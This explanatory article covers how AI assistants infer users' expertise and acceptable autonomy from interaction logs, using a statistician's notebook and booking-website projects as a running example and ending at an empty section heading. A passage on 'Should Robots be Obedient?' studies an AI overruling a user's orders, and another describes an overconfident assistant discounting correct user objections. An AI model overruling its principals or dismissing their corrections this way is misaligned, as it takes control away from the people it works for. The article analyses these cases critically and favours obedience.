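# How AI assistants estimate a user's expertise and trust from interaction logs, and how those estimates lead to over-trust

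## What a user profile estimates

An AI assistant is a program that runs on a large language model and answers requests in ordinary language. Many assistants also edit files, run commands, send messages or change database records. Coding agents are assistants that do this for software work. An assistant typically asks the user for permission before taking a step with consequences. Someone who uses the same assistant every day answers many of these permission requests, and the software can log the answers along with the rest of their interactions.

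A user profile is the set of estimates that software draws from a user's interaction logs. One estimate is what the user knows, which can determine how much the assistant explains. Another is how much the assistant may do in a given project before it has to ask. People use the word "trust" for both, and for a couple of other things, which is a problem because they don't all rise and fall together.

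### One user, two projects

A statistician might use one assistant for two jobs. In the first, she analyzes survey data in a notebook, a document that mixes code, charts and commentary. She has done this kind of work for fifteen years. In the second, she builds a booking website with a live customer database, though she has never built a website before. Mistakes on the website can do more harm, such as deleting a stranger's reservation, whereas a mistake in the notebook usually just wastes an afternoon of her time.

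A user's expertise is what she knows, and it differs by domain. Her *expertise profile* is the assistant's estimate of her expertise in each domain. *Accepted autonomy* is what she would let the assistant do without asking in a given project, a preference she may never have put into words. *Granted autonomy* is what the assistant currently does without asking. *Warranted autonomy* is what the assistant would be justified in doing without asking, given its actual reliability and the harm its mistakes would cause. It doesn't depend on her opinion or the assistant's estimate. *Over-trust* occurs when granted autonomy exceeds warranted autonomy, even if she is content with it.

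| | Analysis notebook | Booking website |
|---|---|---|
| Her expertise | High | Low |
| Accepted autonomy | Narrow: she wants to see most changes | Wide: she lets nearly everything through |
| Warranted autonomy | Fairly wide: errors are cheap and she catches them | Narrow: errors reach customers and she may miss them |

The table leaves out granted autonomy because the assistant has to choose it. The two rows on autonomy are opposites, but the person they describe is not unusual. In the notebook, she insists on approving any change to which survey responses the analysis leaves out, because she knows such a change can easily reverse a result. On the website, she cannot tell a sound database change from a ruinous one, so she gains little from reading each proposal and says yes.

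She is an invented case, and experience can also increase reliance on automation. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people work with automatic systems, cites an experiment in which pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did. It also cites a monitoring experiment where, in one condition, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for the others. So a designer cannot use expertise to infer how much autonomy a user will accept, or a permissive manner to infer how careful they are, and needs separate evidence for each.

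A user's contentment also doesn't show how much autonomy an assistant should have. Lee and See describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship ran aground. Until then, a log of the crew's interventions would have looked like a record of satisfaction. Users can also trust automation too little, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

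Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. An operator who trusts a machine may still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. The same applies to interaction logs, where the statistician's behaviour on a busy Friday reflects her workload as well as her view of the assistant.

They define "overtrust" as trust that exceeds the system's capabilities. The definition given above differs in two ways. It is based on behaviour, because an assistant that sets its own permissions can widen them without any change in the user's attitude. It also includes the harm mistakes could do, as well as capability. An assistant that handled charts and reservations equally reliably should still have less freedom with the reservations.

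### Why one score fails her

Suppose the assistant keeps a single trust score, the share of its proposals that the user approves unchanged. In this made-up example, she has approved 160 of its 200 proposals in the notebook (80%) and 49 of its 50 on the website (98%). The score combines the two, so it is 209 out of 250, or about 84%.

Any cut-off on a single number treats the two projects the same way. If the assistant acts alone above 80%, it now does so in both projects, including on the live database. If it acts alone only above 90%, it asks in both, and she has to confirm every recoloured chart.

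Giving each project its own score would make things worse here. With the cut-off at 90%, the assistant would ask about charts but rewrite customer records without asking. Separate scores fix the pooling, but they still measure how often she says yes, which is at best a clue to accepted autonomy. An approval rate doesn't show that she cannot judge database changes, which belongs in her expertise profile, or that a bad change would hurt customers, which belongs in the estimate of warranted autonomy.

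Lee and See have terms for part of this problem. *Functional specificity* is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or mode of a system instead of the whole. *Resolution* is how finely a judgement of trust distinguishes levels of capability; it is poor when a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. The pooled score lacks both. Their review also reports that, between people, general trust and trust in a specific person or organization do not seem to be reliably related. This evidence applies to software only by analogy, but it gives designers no reason to expect that one general score can replace the specific ones.

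### What the log contains

The raw material is a sequence of events, each with a time, a project and some description of what the assistant was doing.

| Event | Example | What it bears on most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | She says yes to a new chart | Accepted autonomy |
| Denial | She refuses a change to the customer table | Accepted autonomy |
| Edit | She rewrites a regression formula before running it | Her expertise; the assistant's reliability |
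| Revert | She restores yesterday's version of the booking page | The assistant's reliability |
| Interruption | She stops a long task halfway | Accepted autonomy, though she may just have needed the computer |
| Standing permission | She tells the assistant to stop asking before it runs tests | Accepted autonomy for a whole class of actions |
| Later-discovered error | A customer reports a double booking three weeks after the change that caused it | Warranted autonomy |

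An *approval* is consent to one proposed action, plan or change. A *correction* is an edit, reversal or objection, such as a typed "no, that's the wrong test", directed at something the assistant did or said. Unusually, a standing permission changes granted autonomy immediately, with no estimate in between.

The right-hand column overstates what the log can show. A revert may mean that the assistant made a mistake, or that the statistician changed her mind about the colour of a button. Evidence on warranted autonomy is the scarcest, because an error discovered later enters the log only if somebody notices the damage and traces it to the action that caused it.

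The software's estimates of a user affect the log data it uses to update them. Suppose that by Monday evening a user has approved twenty chart changes in a row. The software updates its estimate of what she accepts, and the estimate passes a cut-off, so on Tuesday the assistant redraws charts without asking. Tuesday's log therefore contains no approvals or denials of chart changes, only a record of any she chose to undo. The software then has less evidence for its next estimate because the assistant stopped asking her.

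### Turning events into estimates

Most methods for turning a log into an estimate use the same probability calculation, either exactly or approximately. Suppose the assistant needs to know whether the statistician understands database transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. Before it has seen her do any database work, it might use the share of comparable users who understand transactions, say 20%, as its starting estimate, or *prior*.

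Then she objects that two of the changes in a proposal should go into one transaction. Suppose 30% of users who understand transactions would raise that objection in her place, compared with 3% of users who don't (someone may have told them to, or they may be repeating a phrase from a tutorial). The objection is then ten times as probable if she understands transactions as if she doesn't, so the *likelihood ratio* is ten.

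The updated figure, called the *posterior*, is easiest to work out by counting. Of 1,000 users like her, 200 understand transactions, and 60 of those would object. Of the 800 who don't understand transactions, 24 would object. So 60 of the 84 users who would object, or 71%, understand transactions. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by ten gives 10 to 4, which is also 71%. The posterior then becomes the prior for the next event.

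An event with a likelihood ratio near one barely changes the estimate, however often it occurs in a day's work. The ratio is only as accurate as the two percentages used to calculate it. If half of all beginners copied that objection from a tutorial, it would not be evidence of understanding.

An estimate is *calibrated* if it comes true as often as its number implies. For example, about 71% of the cases to which the assistant assigns 71% should turn out to be true. Lee and See use the word for a related idea, the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. An estimate that is calibrated in the statistical sense can still be wrong about individual projects. The pooled 84% from earlier is perfectly calibrated over her 250 proposals taken together but wrong about each of her projects.

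### Turning estimates into action

Software that uses a user's record to decide whether to ask or act is older than language models. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes two such programs from the MIT Media Laboratory, one that sorted email and one that managed a calendar. Whenever the user did something, the program stored the action and the situation (for email, the sender, the words in the subject line, and whether the user had replied). When a new message arrived, the program found the most similar stored situations, five for example, and predicted the action they best supported. It also calculated a confidence level, which was high when the cases supporting the prediction were much closer to the new situation than those that didn't, and when there were plenty of close cases.

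The program used two confidence thresholds to decide how to act. It offered a suggestion when its confidence passed the "tell-me" threshold, and acted without prior approval when its confidence passed the higher "do-it" threshold, keeping a list of these actions for the user to inspect afterwards. The user set both thresholds separately for each kind of action, and could set them higher for actions that were hard to reverse. Maes and Kozierok also argued that the program should start with limited abilities and gain more gradually, so that the user had time to learn how it made decisions. They thought an agent that was sophisticated from the first day would leave people feeling that they had lost control.

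The confidence level was a prediction of what the user would do, based on what the user had done before. This works well in the notebook, where the user's habits are worth imitating, but on the website the same method would grow more confident as it learned to copy a beginner's habits more closely. Protection against costly mistakes depended on the "do-it" threshold, which reflected the user's own sense of what was risky.

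Maes presented the programme to a wider readership in *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (Communications of the ACM, 1994). Brandeis University's lecture notes on the article, titled *Agents*, list its two central problems as competence, which is how an agent acquires the knowledge to help, and trust, which is how to guarantee that the user feels comfortable delegating. Comfort is close to what accepted autonomy measures. A designer could guarantee that comfort and still have an agent that users over-trust. In remarks from 1995 collected by Elon University, Maes said that agents would always make mistakes and that trust had to be earned over time.

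Five years after that article, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* showed how to calculate the thresholds that Maes and Kozierok had left to the user. The calculation weighs the benefits of acting against the drawbacks. Horvitz's system, LookOut, worked inside Microsoft's Outlook mail program. It read each message the user opened, estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something, and then waited, asked, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment. Its classifier began with about 1,000 example messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and kept learning from the log. If a calendar was opened within a set time of a message, LookOut stored that message as relevant.

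The rule is to pick the option with the highest expected utility, meaning its value averaged over the possible cases and weighted by their probabilities. Write *p* for the probability that the user wants the service. Then

expected utility of acting = *p* × (value of acting when wanted) + (1 − *p*) × (value of acting when unwanted)

and waiting has a formula of the same shape. Let *B* be what a wanted action gains over waiting, and *H* what an unwanted action loses compared with leaving things alone. Acting beats waiting when *p* is greater than *H* / (*H* + *B*). The threshold follows from the stakes, so it moves when they do. Horvitz gives the example of a user deep in another task, for whom an unwanted window is more of a nuisance, so the system should require a higher probability before it opens one.

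The assistant can also ask, which is usually better than an unwanted action and worse than a wanted one. In the statistician's example, again with invented numbers, we can measure every harm in interruptions. A question counts as 1, whatever her answer, failing to do something she wanted counts as 5, and an unwanted chart in the notebook counts as 4. If the assistant could only act or wait, it should act when the probability that she wants the action is above 4/9, or 44%. If it can also ask, it should wait below 20%, ask between 20% and 75%, and act above 75%. On the website, suppose an unwanted change to customer records counts as 100. The lower threshold stays at 20%, but the upper one rises to 99%. Under the same rule, an assistant that is 90% sure she wants an action should therefore take it in the notebook but ask first on the website, a difference that a single trust score could not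 produce.

LookOut shipped with default utilities, and users could replace them or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that anyone who picks a threshold by hand implicitly assumes some set of utilities. In LookOut this assumption carried little risk, because a wrong guess opened an unneeded calendar page, and the user could edit a draft appointment before saving it.

The rule works less well for a live database, for two reasons. First, Horvitz's *p* is only the probability that the user *wants* the action. How much autonomy the assistant should have also depends on the probability that it will do the action well, which can't be estimated from a record of her wishes. Second, someone has to know that a careless change to the customer table does as much harm as a hundred interruptions, not four, and on the website the statistician is the person least able to judge that.

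## Estimating expertise from corrections and mistakes

An assistant could better judge how far to rely on the statistician's approval of work on the website if it knew how well she understands databases. The way she writes gives some indication, but claims that turn out right or wrong tell it more. If she objects that a query counts cancelled bookings twice, someone can test whether she is right, but an approval seldom contains a claim to check.

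As an invented example, suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.5 that a user is a database expert, and that experts' corrections are right 90% of the time and novices' 60%. Novices do fairly well because many of the assistant's mistakes are obvious. If a test confirms the user's correction, the likelihood ratio is 90 to 60, or 1.5, and the estimate rises to 0.60. If the test shows that the correction was wrong, the ratio is 10 to 40, or 0.25, and the estimate falls to 0.20. A wrong correction moves the estimate further than a right one because even novices are usually right. After one wrong correction, three confirmed ones would not quite bring the estimate back to 0.5.

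### Knowledge tracing

Teaching software has made this kind of calculation for decades. Corbett and Anderson (1992), in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, evaluated a program that taught beginners to code. The program divided programming into several hundred rules, such as how to extract part of a list, and estimated the probability that each student had learned each rule. After each step of an exercise, it updated the probability for the rule that step required. It kept giving students exercises until the probability for every rule in the section had reached 0.95.

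The update uses four numbers for each rule. One is the probability that a student knows the rule before using it for the first time. The *slip* probability, *S*, is the chance that someone who knows the rule gets a step wrong anyway. The *guess* probability, *G*, is the chance that someone who doesn't know it gets the step right. The last number, *T*, is the chance of learning the rule at each opportunity to use it. If *L* is the current estimate, then

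estimate after a right answer = *L*(1 − *S*) / [*L*(1 − *S*) + (1 − *L*)*G*]

estimate after a wrong answer = *LS* / [*LS* + (1 − *L*)(1 − *G*)]

The statistician's example uses the same calculation, with a slip of 0.10 and a guess of 0.60. Knowledge tracing then accounts for learning by multiplying the probability that she still doesn't know the rule by *T* and adding the result to the estimate. If *T* is 0.1, her estimate of 0.60 becomes 0.64 and her estimate of 0.20 becomes 0.28.

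That last step suits a tutor, which tells students about their mistakes and lets them try again. An assistant often fixes the mistake itself, so the user may learn nothing. If a designer copied the formula with *T* at 0.1, a user's estimate would rise from 5% to 11% after a wrong correction, because the formula adds more for assumed learning than it subtracts for the error.

Corbett and Anderson followed 25 students and found that the tutor's predictions were decent, with a correlation of 0.71 between predicted and actual accuracy across 203 steps of the required exercises. But students who had needed more exercises to reach 0.95 tended to do worse on the quiz afterwards (a correlation of −0.44), although the tutor had put them all at the same standard. This may be because it used the same four numbers for every student, and so overestimated those who made more errors. Some students may also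 have learned rules that worked in the exercises but weren't the ones the tutor was meant to teach. For example, they could handle simple lists with an everyday idea of what a list is, but then fail when one list contained another. An AI assistant could similarly overestimate someone who fixes booking queries by copying a pattern from last week.

The method needs a log containing a sequence of graded attempts, each labelled with the skill it required. An entry recording that she rewrote a query has neither a grade nor a skill label. The designer also needs values for the four parameters, normally estimated from other users' data. Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026) note in *StanBKT* that quite different values can fit the same answers equally well. For example, a long run of right answers could come from people who know a lot or from people who guess well. To address this, they start with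 plausible ranges for the parameters and use other users' data to inform the estimates for users with little data. They also list variants that allow for forgetting, which the original tutor left out. An assistant that keeps a profile for months probably needs one of these variants.

### Allowing for difficulty

Standard knowledge tracing has no parameters for individual students or items, as *Learning meets Assessment* (2018) points out. If two mistakes fall under the same skill, catching a misspelled column name therefore counts as much as catching a fault that appears only when two customers book the same slot at the same instant.

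Item response theory, the statistical framework behind most large national and international school assessments, gives each question its own difficulty. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, review the main versions. The simplest, the Rasch model, is

probability of a right answer = e^(*θ* − *b*) / (1 + e^(*θ* − *b*))

where *θ* is the person's ability and *b* the difficulty of the question. Both are on the same scale, so someone whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. Suppose database experts have an ability of 2 and novices 0, the misspelled column has a difficulty of −1, and the double-booking fault has a difficulty of 2. Starting from 0.5 again:

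| What she does | Experts who would | Novices who would | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches the misspelled column | 95% | 73% | 0.57 |
| Misses it | 5% | 27% | 0.15 |
| Catches the double-booking fault | 50% | 12% | 0.81 |
| Misses it | 50% | 88% | 0.36 |

Catching a hard-to-spot fault is strong evidence that a user has expertise, and missing an easy one is strong evidence that they lack it. Catching an easy fault or missing a hard one is weaker evidence.

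Fuller models also give each question a *discrimination*, which sets how steeply the chance of a right answer rises with ability. When discrimination is low, strong and weak respondents do about equally well, so the answer is poor evidence of ability however hard the question is. A third parameter sets a minimum chance of a right answer to account for lucky guesses, much like the guess probability in knowledge tracing.

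Two users of an assistant never see the same set of mistakes, so counts of their right corrections are not comparable. Exam methods can handle this problem. Chen and colleagues explain that once the questions' parameters, such as difficulty, are known, an examiner can estimate ability from any subset of the questions and compare people who answered different ones. But examiners get those parameters by giving the same question to many people, and most mistakes in a log happen once, to one user. A designer could group mistakes into types, or predict their difficulty from the text, as *R2DE* (2020) does for newly written exam questions. Any error in the predicted difficulty would make the estimate of the user less accurate.

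Both methods also assume that a person's answers are independent of one another once their knowledge is accounted for. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains this informally as meaning that two items are correlated only because stronger respondents do better on both. Answers in interaction logs can easily violate this assumption. Suppose the assistant leaves out a transaction in five proposals, and the statistician objects to all five because a colleague once told her to look out for this. With the likelihood ratio of 1.5 from earlier, five separate updates would raise the estimate of her expertise from 0.5 to 0.88, but she has shown only one piece of knowledge, which justifies a single update to 0.60.

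### Error rates without an answer key

Most of what users tell an assistant is never marked right or wrong. Medicine has the same problem, since doctors disagree about patients and often nobody can establish who was right. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the correct answers. One of its data sets came from five anaesthetists who had rated the same patients' fitness for surgery.

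The method starts from a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority opinion. It uses those guesses to tabulate how often each rater chooses each label for each true answer. It then re-estimates the true answers, giving more weight to raters who look reliable, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure". With little data per rater, a designer can use the simpler "one-coin" version described in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018), which gives each rater a single error rate.

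This method works on ungraded logs if they contain several independent judgements of the same thing. For yes-or-no judgements, Walter and Irwig (1988) show in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* that at least three raters are needed unless the analyst assumes something more. Each rater has two unknown error rates (false alarms and misses), and the share of true cases is also unknown. Two raters therefore leave five unknowns, but their answers supply only three independent counts. With three raters, there are seven unknowns and seven independent counts.

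In the worked example, three experienced readers looked for thickened lung linings in the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. The method estimated that the readers had missed 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1% of the real cases. Grading each reader against the majority would have given 14.5%, 25.0% and 15.8%, which is too low because a case that most readers missed isn't counted as a case. The margins of error were wide because only about 5% of the men had the condition.

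The second reader looks worst, but Walter and Irwig caution that he may have been less accurate or may only have used different criteria. The first and third readers may also have shared some of their errors. Shared errors matter for assistants because the easiest second opinion to get is from another copy of the same model. If both copies make the same mistake and the statistician spots it, she is outnumbered two to one, and the method classifies her as the unreliable rater.

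An ordinary log has only two raters, the user and the assistant, so the method needs outside information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to just two language-model classifiers. It used 400 items labelled by people to set the starting values, and assumed that the classifiers were right more often than wrong. On the booking website, test results or an occasional review by a database engineer could provide the outside information.

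### An objection that nobody checks

Walter and Irwig describe analysts who, without outside evidence, treat one observer, such as a senior clinician, as free of error and grade the others against that person, which biases the others' estimated error rates. An assistant does nearly the same when it judges a user's objection by its own original answer, and the more accurate it assumes itself to be, the closer the match.

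Suppose experts object to 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, while novices object to 30% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. When a user objects and no test can show who is right, she could be an expert who has caught a mistake or a novice who has misread something. Which is more likely depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If the assistant estimates its own accuracy at 70%, it expects an expert to object to 27.5% of its answers (0.3 × 80% plus 0.7 × 5%) and a novice to object to 23%, so the objection is slight evidence that she is an expert. If it estimates its accuracy at more than about 77%, the objection is evidence that she is a novice.

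| Accuracy the assistant assumes | Answers experts would object to | Answers novices would object to | Estimate after her objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 27.5% | 23% | 0.54 |
| 90% | 12.5% | 21% | 0.37 |
| 99% | 5.75% | 20.1% | 0.22 |

The switch comes at an accuracy of about 77%. Above that, every unchecked objection lowers the estimate.

If the assistant really is right 99% of the time, this is reasonable, because most people who object will be mistaken. But suppose it assumes 99% and is actually right 70% of the time. Over ten answers, an expert will object about three times and a novice about twice. If the assistant starts from 0.5 and also counts each answer they don't object to as evidence, its estimate falls to 0.23 for the novice and 0.07 for the expert, even though the expert corrected it well.

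With the accuracy set correctly at 70%, the same ten answers would give 0.53 for the expert and 0.47 for the novice. That is hardly a distinction at all, so unchecked objections are weak evidence even when the assistant knows its own limits. A test makes them far more useful. If it shows that the answer was wrong, her objection raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.73, and if the answer was right, the estimate falls to 0.20. (The 0.73 is higher than the 0.60 at the start of this section because it also takes into account that novices let most wrong answers through.)

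Overconfidence also makes the assistant less likely to run the test. By the same figures, if someone it rates at 0.5 objects, an assistant that is normally right 70% of the time should estimate a 65% chance that its answer was wrong. If it assumes it is right 99% of the time, it will estimate only 4%, and a rule that tests only doubtful answers would not test this answer. So the accuracy figure should come from tests of the assistant's work on the kind of task in question, not from its own confidence.

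### Corrections in real conversations

Those objection rates are invented, and real logs are messier. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studies two large public collections of chats. WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. LMSYS comes from a website where people compare anonymous models, so many of its users are there more to test the models than to get help with a task.

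The team labelled 109 conversations by hand, recording whether each user message after the first contained praise, negative feedback or neither. Negative feedback could be a rephrased request, a complaint that the answer was wrong, a complaint with a correction, or a request for missing information. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback. In LMSYS, 43 of 74 did, rising to 24 of 25 from the fifth message on. The LMSYS figures are probably too high, because the team reused conversations in which earlier researchers had already marked feedback. Praise was rare in both collections.

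Much of this feedback would help little in estimating expertise. Asking the assistant to label the y-axis of a chart counts as negative feedback, but it is almost no evidence of whether someone understands statistics. Users who rephrase a request or ask for more detail usually make no claim that could be marked right or wrong.

Software also has to find the feedback first. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small model, read whole conversations and pick out the feedback. It found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained some. Newer models may do better, but at that rate the software would log nearly two in three objections as no objection.

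The team also tested whether feedback could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that had drawn negative feedback, once using what the user had said and once from the original request alone, and then trained smaller models on the results. For Vicuna-7B trained on WildChat data, using the feedback raised the score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, from 6.38 to 6.86. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, it lowered the score from 27.97 to 23.38, below the 26.0 the model scored before this training. They suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model trained to infer unstated wishes follows those requests less closely.

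Praise was also a flawed signal. The prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and the researchers found examples of users praising models for going along with requests the models should have refused. These findings show that a correction can be what one person wanted from one answer and still be a poor guide to the next answer, but they don't measure whether the users' corrections were true.

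### When to overrule the user

If an assistant has good reason to think a user makes mistakes, it might sometimes serve her better by ignoring what she says. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) worked out when this is true. In their model, a person repeatedly gives orders to a robot, their word for any autonomous system. Each possible action has features, such as speed or cost, and the person gives each feature a weight according to how much she cares about it. She knows these weights, but the robot doesn't. She is more likely to order better actions, but sometimes she orders a worse one. A parameter, *β*, sets how random her orders are. When *β* is zero, she always orders the best action, and as it grows, her orders approach pure chance.

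A robot can infer a user's preference weights from her past orders, then take whichever action scores best on those weights, even if she has just ordered something else. If its model of her is correct, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys, because it picks the action with the highest expected value given everything it has seen, and her order is always one of the options. If she sometimes makes mistakes, it does strictly better. In the long run, it follows her orders only when they are the best available actions. The more error-prone she is, the more the robot eventually gains by overruling her, although these gains take longer to reach because her orders are noisier evidence of what she wants.

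That is a valid argument against blind obedience, but it depends heavily on the model being correct. Milli and colleagues studied two ways the model could be wrong.

The robot may misjudge how erratic she is. The theoretically optimal robot balances her orders against its prior beliefs about her preferences, so if it overestimates how often she errs, it relies on her orders too little. This resembles the overconfident assistant above. A simpler robot has no prior and uses the preference weights that make her past orders most probable. A wrong *β* scales all of its estimated weights by the same factor. This doesn't change how the robot ranks actions, so it acts as it would have with the right *β*.

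The robot's model may also leave out something she cares about. Suppose she orders the assistant to mark cancelled bookings as inactive instead of deleting them, because the business must keep records for its accountant. If the assistant's model covers only speed and storage, her order looks like a mistake, and so do later orders like it. In the simulations, a robot whose model lacked relevant features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that always followed orders. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient, but it still did better than one that always followed orders.

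Milli and colleagues propose a check for missing features. After a single order, the simpler robot will carry it out if some set of preferences would make that order the best choice. So the robot obeys its first orders (ten in their simulation) and works out for each one whether it would have chosen the same action from that order alone. If it often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing a feature, and it should go on obeying. This robot did better than the one without the check when features were missing, and about as well when none were.

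They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should "err on the side of obedience". That seems right for objections. If the statistician objects to a database change, pausing does little harm, even when the assistant estimates her expertise at 0.22.

The argument applies less well to the website as a whole. In the model, she knows what she wants and her errors are random. Her errors with databases are more likely to be systematic, such as never asking whether a backup exists, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't err at random. The robot also knows the features of every action, whereas an assistant may be wrong about what its own change will do. The robot can only obey or overrule her, but an assistant could also ask her a question or run a test. If she orders the assistant to stop asking before it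 changes customer records, obedience offers no protection, because the assistant would be widening its own autonomy on the word of someone who can't judge the risk.

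## Estimating expertise from what users write

Most messages to an assistant contain no testable claims. The statistician asks questions, describes what she wants and pastes in error messages. Her wording still gives clues to her expertise. In the notebook she might write "cluster the standard errors by household", and on the website "the calendar thing is showing people twice".

The simplest way to estimate expertise from a user's writing is to ask a language model. The software gives the model the user's message and short definitions of several levels, from novice to expert, and the model picks one. Unlike knowledge tracing, this method doesn't require the designer to supply slip and guess probabilities. But the designer can't know how reliable the model's picks are without comparing many of them with a separate measure of what users know.

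### Vocabulary and phrasing

Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog (2026) made that comparison in *RecQuest*, using 515 conversations between paid participants and a shopping chatbot. Each participant read a short story about someone who needed a bicycle, laptop, digital camera, smartwatch or pair of running shoes, such as a camera for photographing distant birds from uneven trails, and tried to find the one product that met that person's needs. Because the story set the requirements, participants couldn't just talk about the features they already knew. Beforehand, they had marked 30 factual statements about that kind of product as true or false. The researchers called the lowest-scoring fifth novices and the highest-scoring fifth experts.

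In a study by Kostric and colleagues, experts were more likely to use words such as "autofocus", "brake" and "battery", while novices were more likely to use words such as "good", "comfort" and "recommend". Experts also named more technical features per conversation, 9.0 against 6.8, but they wrote more, with about 10.7 messages of 17.3 words each compared with 9.9 messages of 14.0 words. Their totals were roughly 185 and 138 words, so both groups named about one technical feature in every 20 words. A program that counts technical terms would therefore partly measure how much people write. Kostric and colleagues acknowledge that talkativeness, personality and command of the language may all affect the results.

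Two language models, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3 70B, then read the conversations and sorted the participants into three levels of expertise. They were right between 21% and 49% of the time, depending on the prompt. Two smaller models trained on 310 of the conversations were right about 52% of the time on the rest. Picking a level at random would be right 33% of the time. Always answering "intermediate" would have been more accurate than every method in the study, because the labels put about 60% of participants in that group.

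Accuracy undervalues a method that tries to find the novices and experts. The study also reports macro-F1, which scores each of the three levels separately and weights them equally. Each level's score combines the share of its members that the method finds with the share of the method's labels for that level that are correct. Always answering "intermediate" would score 0.25, random guessing would score about 0.31, and the best prompt scored 0.38. So the models could infer something about expertise from ten or so messages, but not much.

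### Guessing from one message

In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) tested how consistently GPT-4o estimates a user's expertise from a single message. They gave it each question five times, and each time asked it to rate the sender's expertise at one of five levels or as "unknown". The questions came from two exam collections, MMLU-Pro, which covers many university subjects, and ARC-MCAS, which covers school science.

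Cao and Huang measured agreement between the five guesses on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement. A plain prompt scored 41 on the first collection and 31 on the second. Asking the model to reason step by step scored 28 and 70, but the 70 is misleading because the model answered "unknown" 90% of the time. Taking a majority vote over several guesses scored 85 and 75, which they attribute to the voting rather than to a better understanding of the user.

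They treat the "unknown" answers as failures, but "unknown" looks like the right answer for these questions, because an exam question contains almost no evidence about the person who sent it. Some models made the mistake of confidently naming a level.

The statistician creates the same difficulty whenever she pastes in an error message full of database terms, or a sentence from a tutorial that she wants explained. Cao and Huang point out that anyone can copy a question full of jargon and look like an expert. They didn't measure how often pasted jargon misleads a model, but their argument is a reason for software to keep pasted text separate from what she typed herself.

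### Typing rhythm and earlier messages

People may type a familiar technical term faster than one they have just learned. *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) combined this clue with the text of a message and the user's history. The 40 participants were students, mostly of chemistry, computing or business. Each spent 25 minutes with a chatbot on a task in each of the three subjects, so most of the work was outside their own field. Before sending a query, they rated their familiarity with its topic on a five-point scale from novice to expert. This produced 1,270 rated queries.

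For every word, the software recorded how long the student held each key, the time between keystrokes, the typing speed and the number of backspaces, and summarized these measurements in twelve numbers. GPT-4.1 then received the query, these numbers, and ten other queries from the same student with the student's own ratings. It was instructed to estimate the student's usual level from the ten examples and then adjust it, normally by no more than one level. A request for a definition usually lowered the estimate, and a question about applying an idea could raise it. Hesitant typing on technical terms could lower the estimate further, but fluent typing alone couldn't raise it.

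The results are average errors, in levels, between the estimate and the student's own rating:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| ExPerT (text, typing and ten rated examples) | 0.398 |
| Text and ten rated examples | 0.488 |
| Typing and ten rated examples | 0.790 |
| Always "novice" | 0.95 |
| Best earlier method | 1.162 |

I calculated the "always novice" row from the paper's published counts; the paper doesn't include it. Students rated 651 queries as novice, 245 as beginner, 209 as intermediate, 120 as proficient and 45 as expert. Guessing "novice" every time would be off by zero levels for each novice query, one for each beginner query, and so on up to four for each expert query, for a total of 1,203 levels over 1,270 queries.

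Park and colleagues report that ExPerT cut the error of the best earlier method by 65.7%. But that method did worse than always guessing "novice" regardless of the user, as did the other three earlier methods they tried, with errors of 1.25 to 1.35. The best earlier method also ran on LLaMA-2-7B, a much older and smaller model than GPT-4.1. Compared with always guessing "novice", ExPerT still cut the error by a large amount, 58%.

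It's harder to tell where the improvement came from, because someone who has rated most of her queries "beginner" will probably rate the next one "beginner" too. The paper doesn't include the obvious comparison with a program that just repeats the most common rating among the ten examples. Three conventional classifiers, trained on the same text and typing data but without a language model or rated examples in a prompt, had errors between 0.87 and 1.03, about as large as the error from always guessing "novice". ExPerT also did worse when its examples came from other students.

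In one of the paper's cases, a student who self-rated as an expert wrote, "Tell me everything that you know about priority scheduling and multilevel queue scheduling". Given the text and examples, the model guessed "novice", because such a broad request sounds like a beginner's. The full version guessed "expert". Its explanation cited fluent typing, but also the query's similarity to an earlier one rated "expert".

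Adding typing data reduced the error from 0.488 to 0.398, but a difference in instructions might account for some of that improvement. Only the full version told the model to start from the student's usual level and make a small adjustment. Typing speed varied with self-rated expertise in this study, but as Park and colleagues acknowledge, it also varies with tiredness, keyboards and motor impairments. An assistant could therefore underestimate the expertise of someone with a motor impairment. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, which people often do when building a website.

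ExPerT was best at recognizing novices and worst at recognizing experts, of whom it had few examples. It needs ten self-ratings to work this well. An assistant that already has ten self-ratings from the statistician could use them directly, and it isn't clear how much the rest of the method would add.

### What longer logs add

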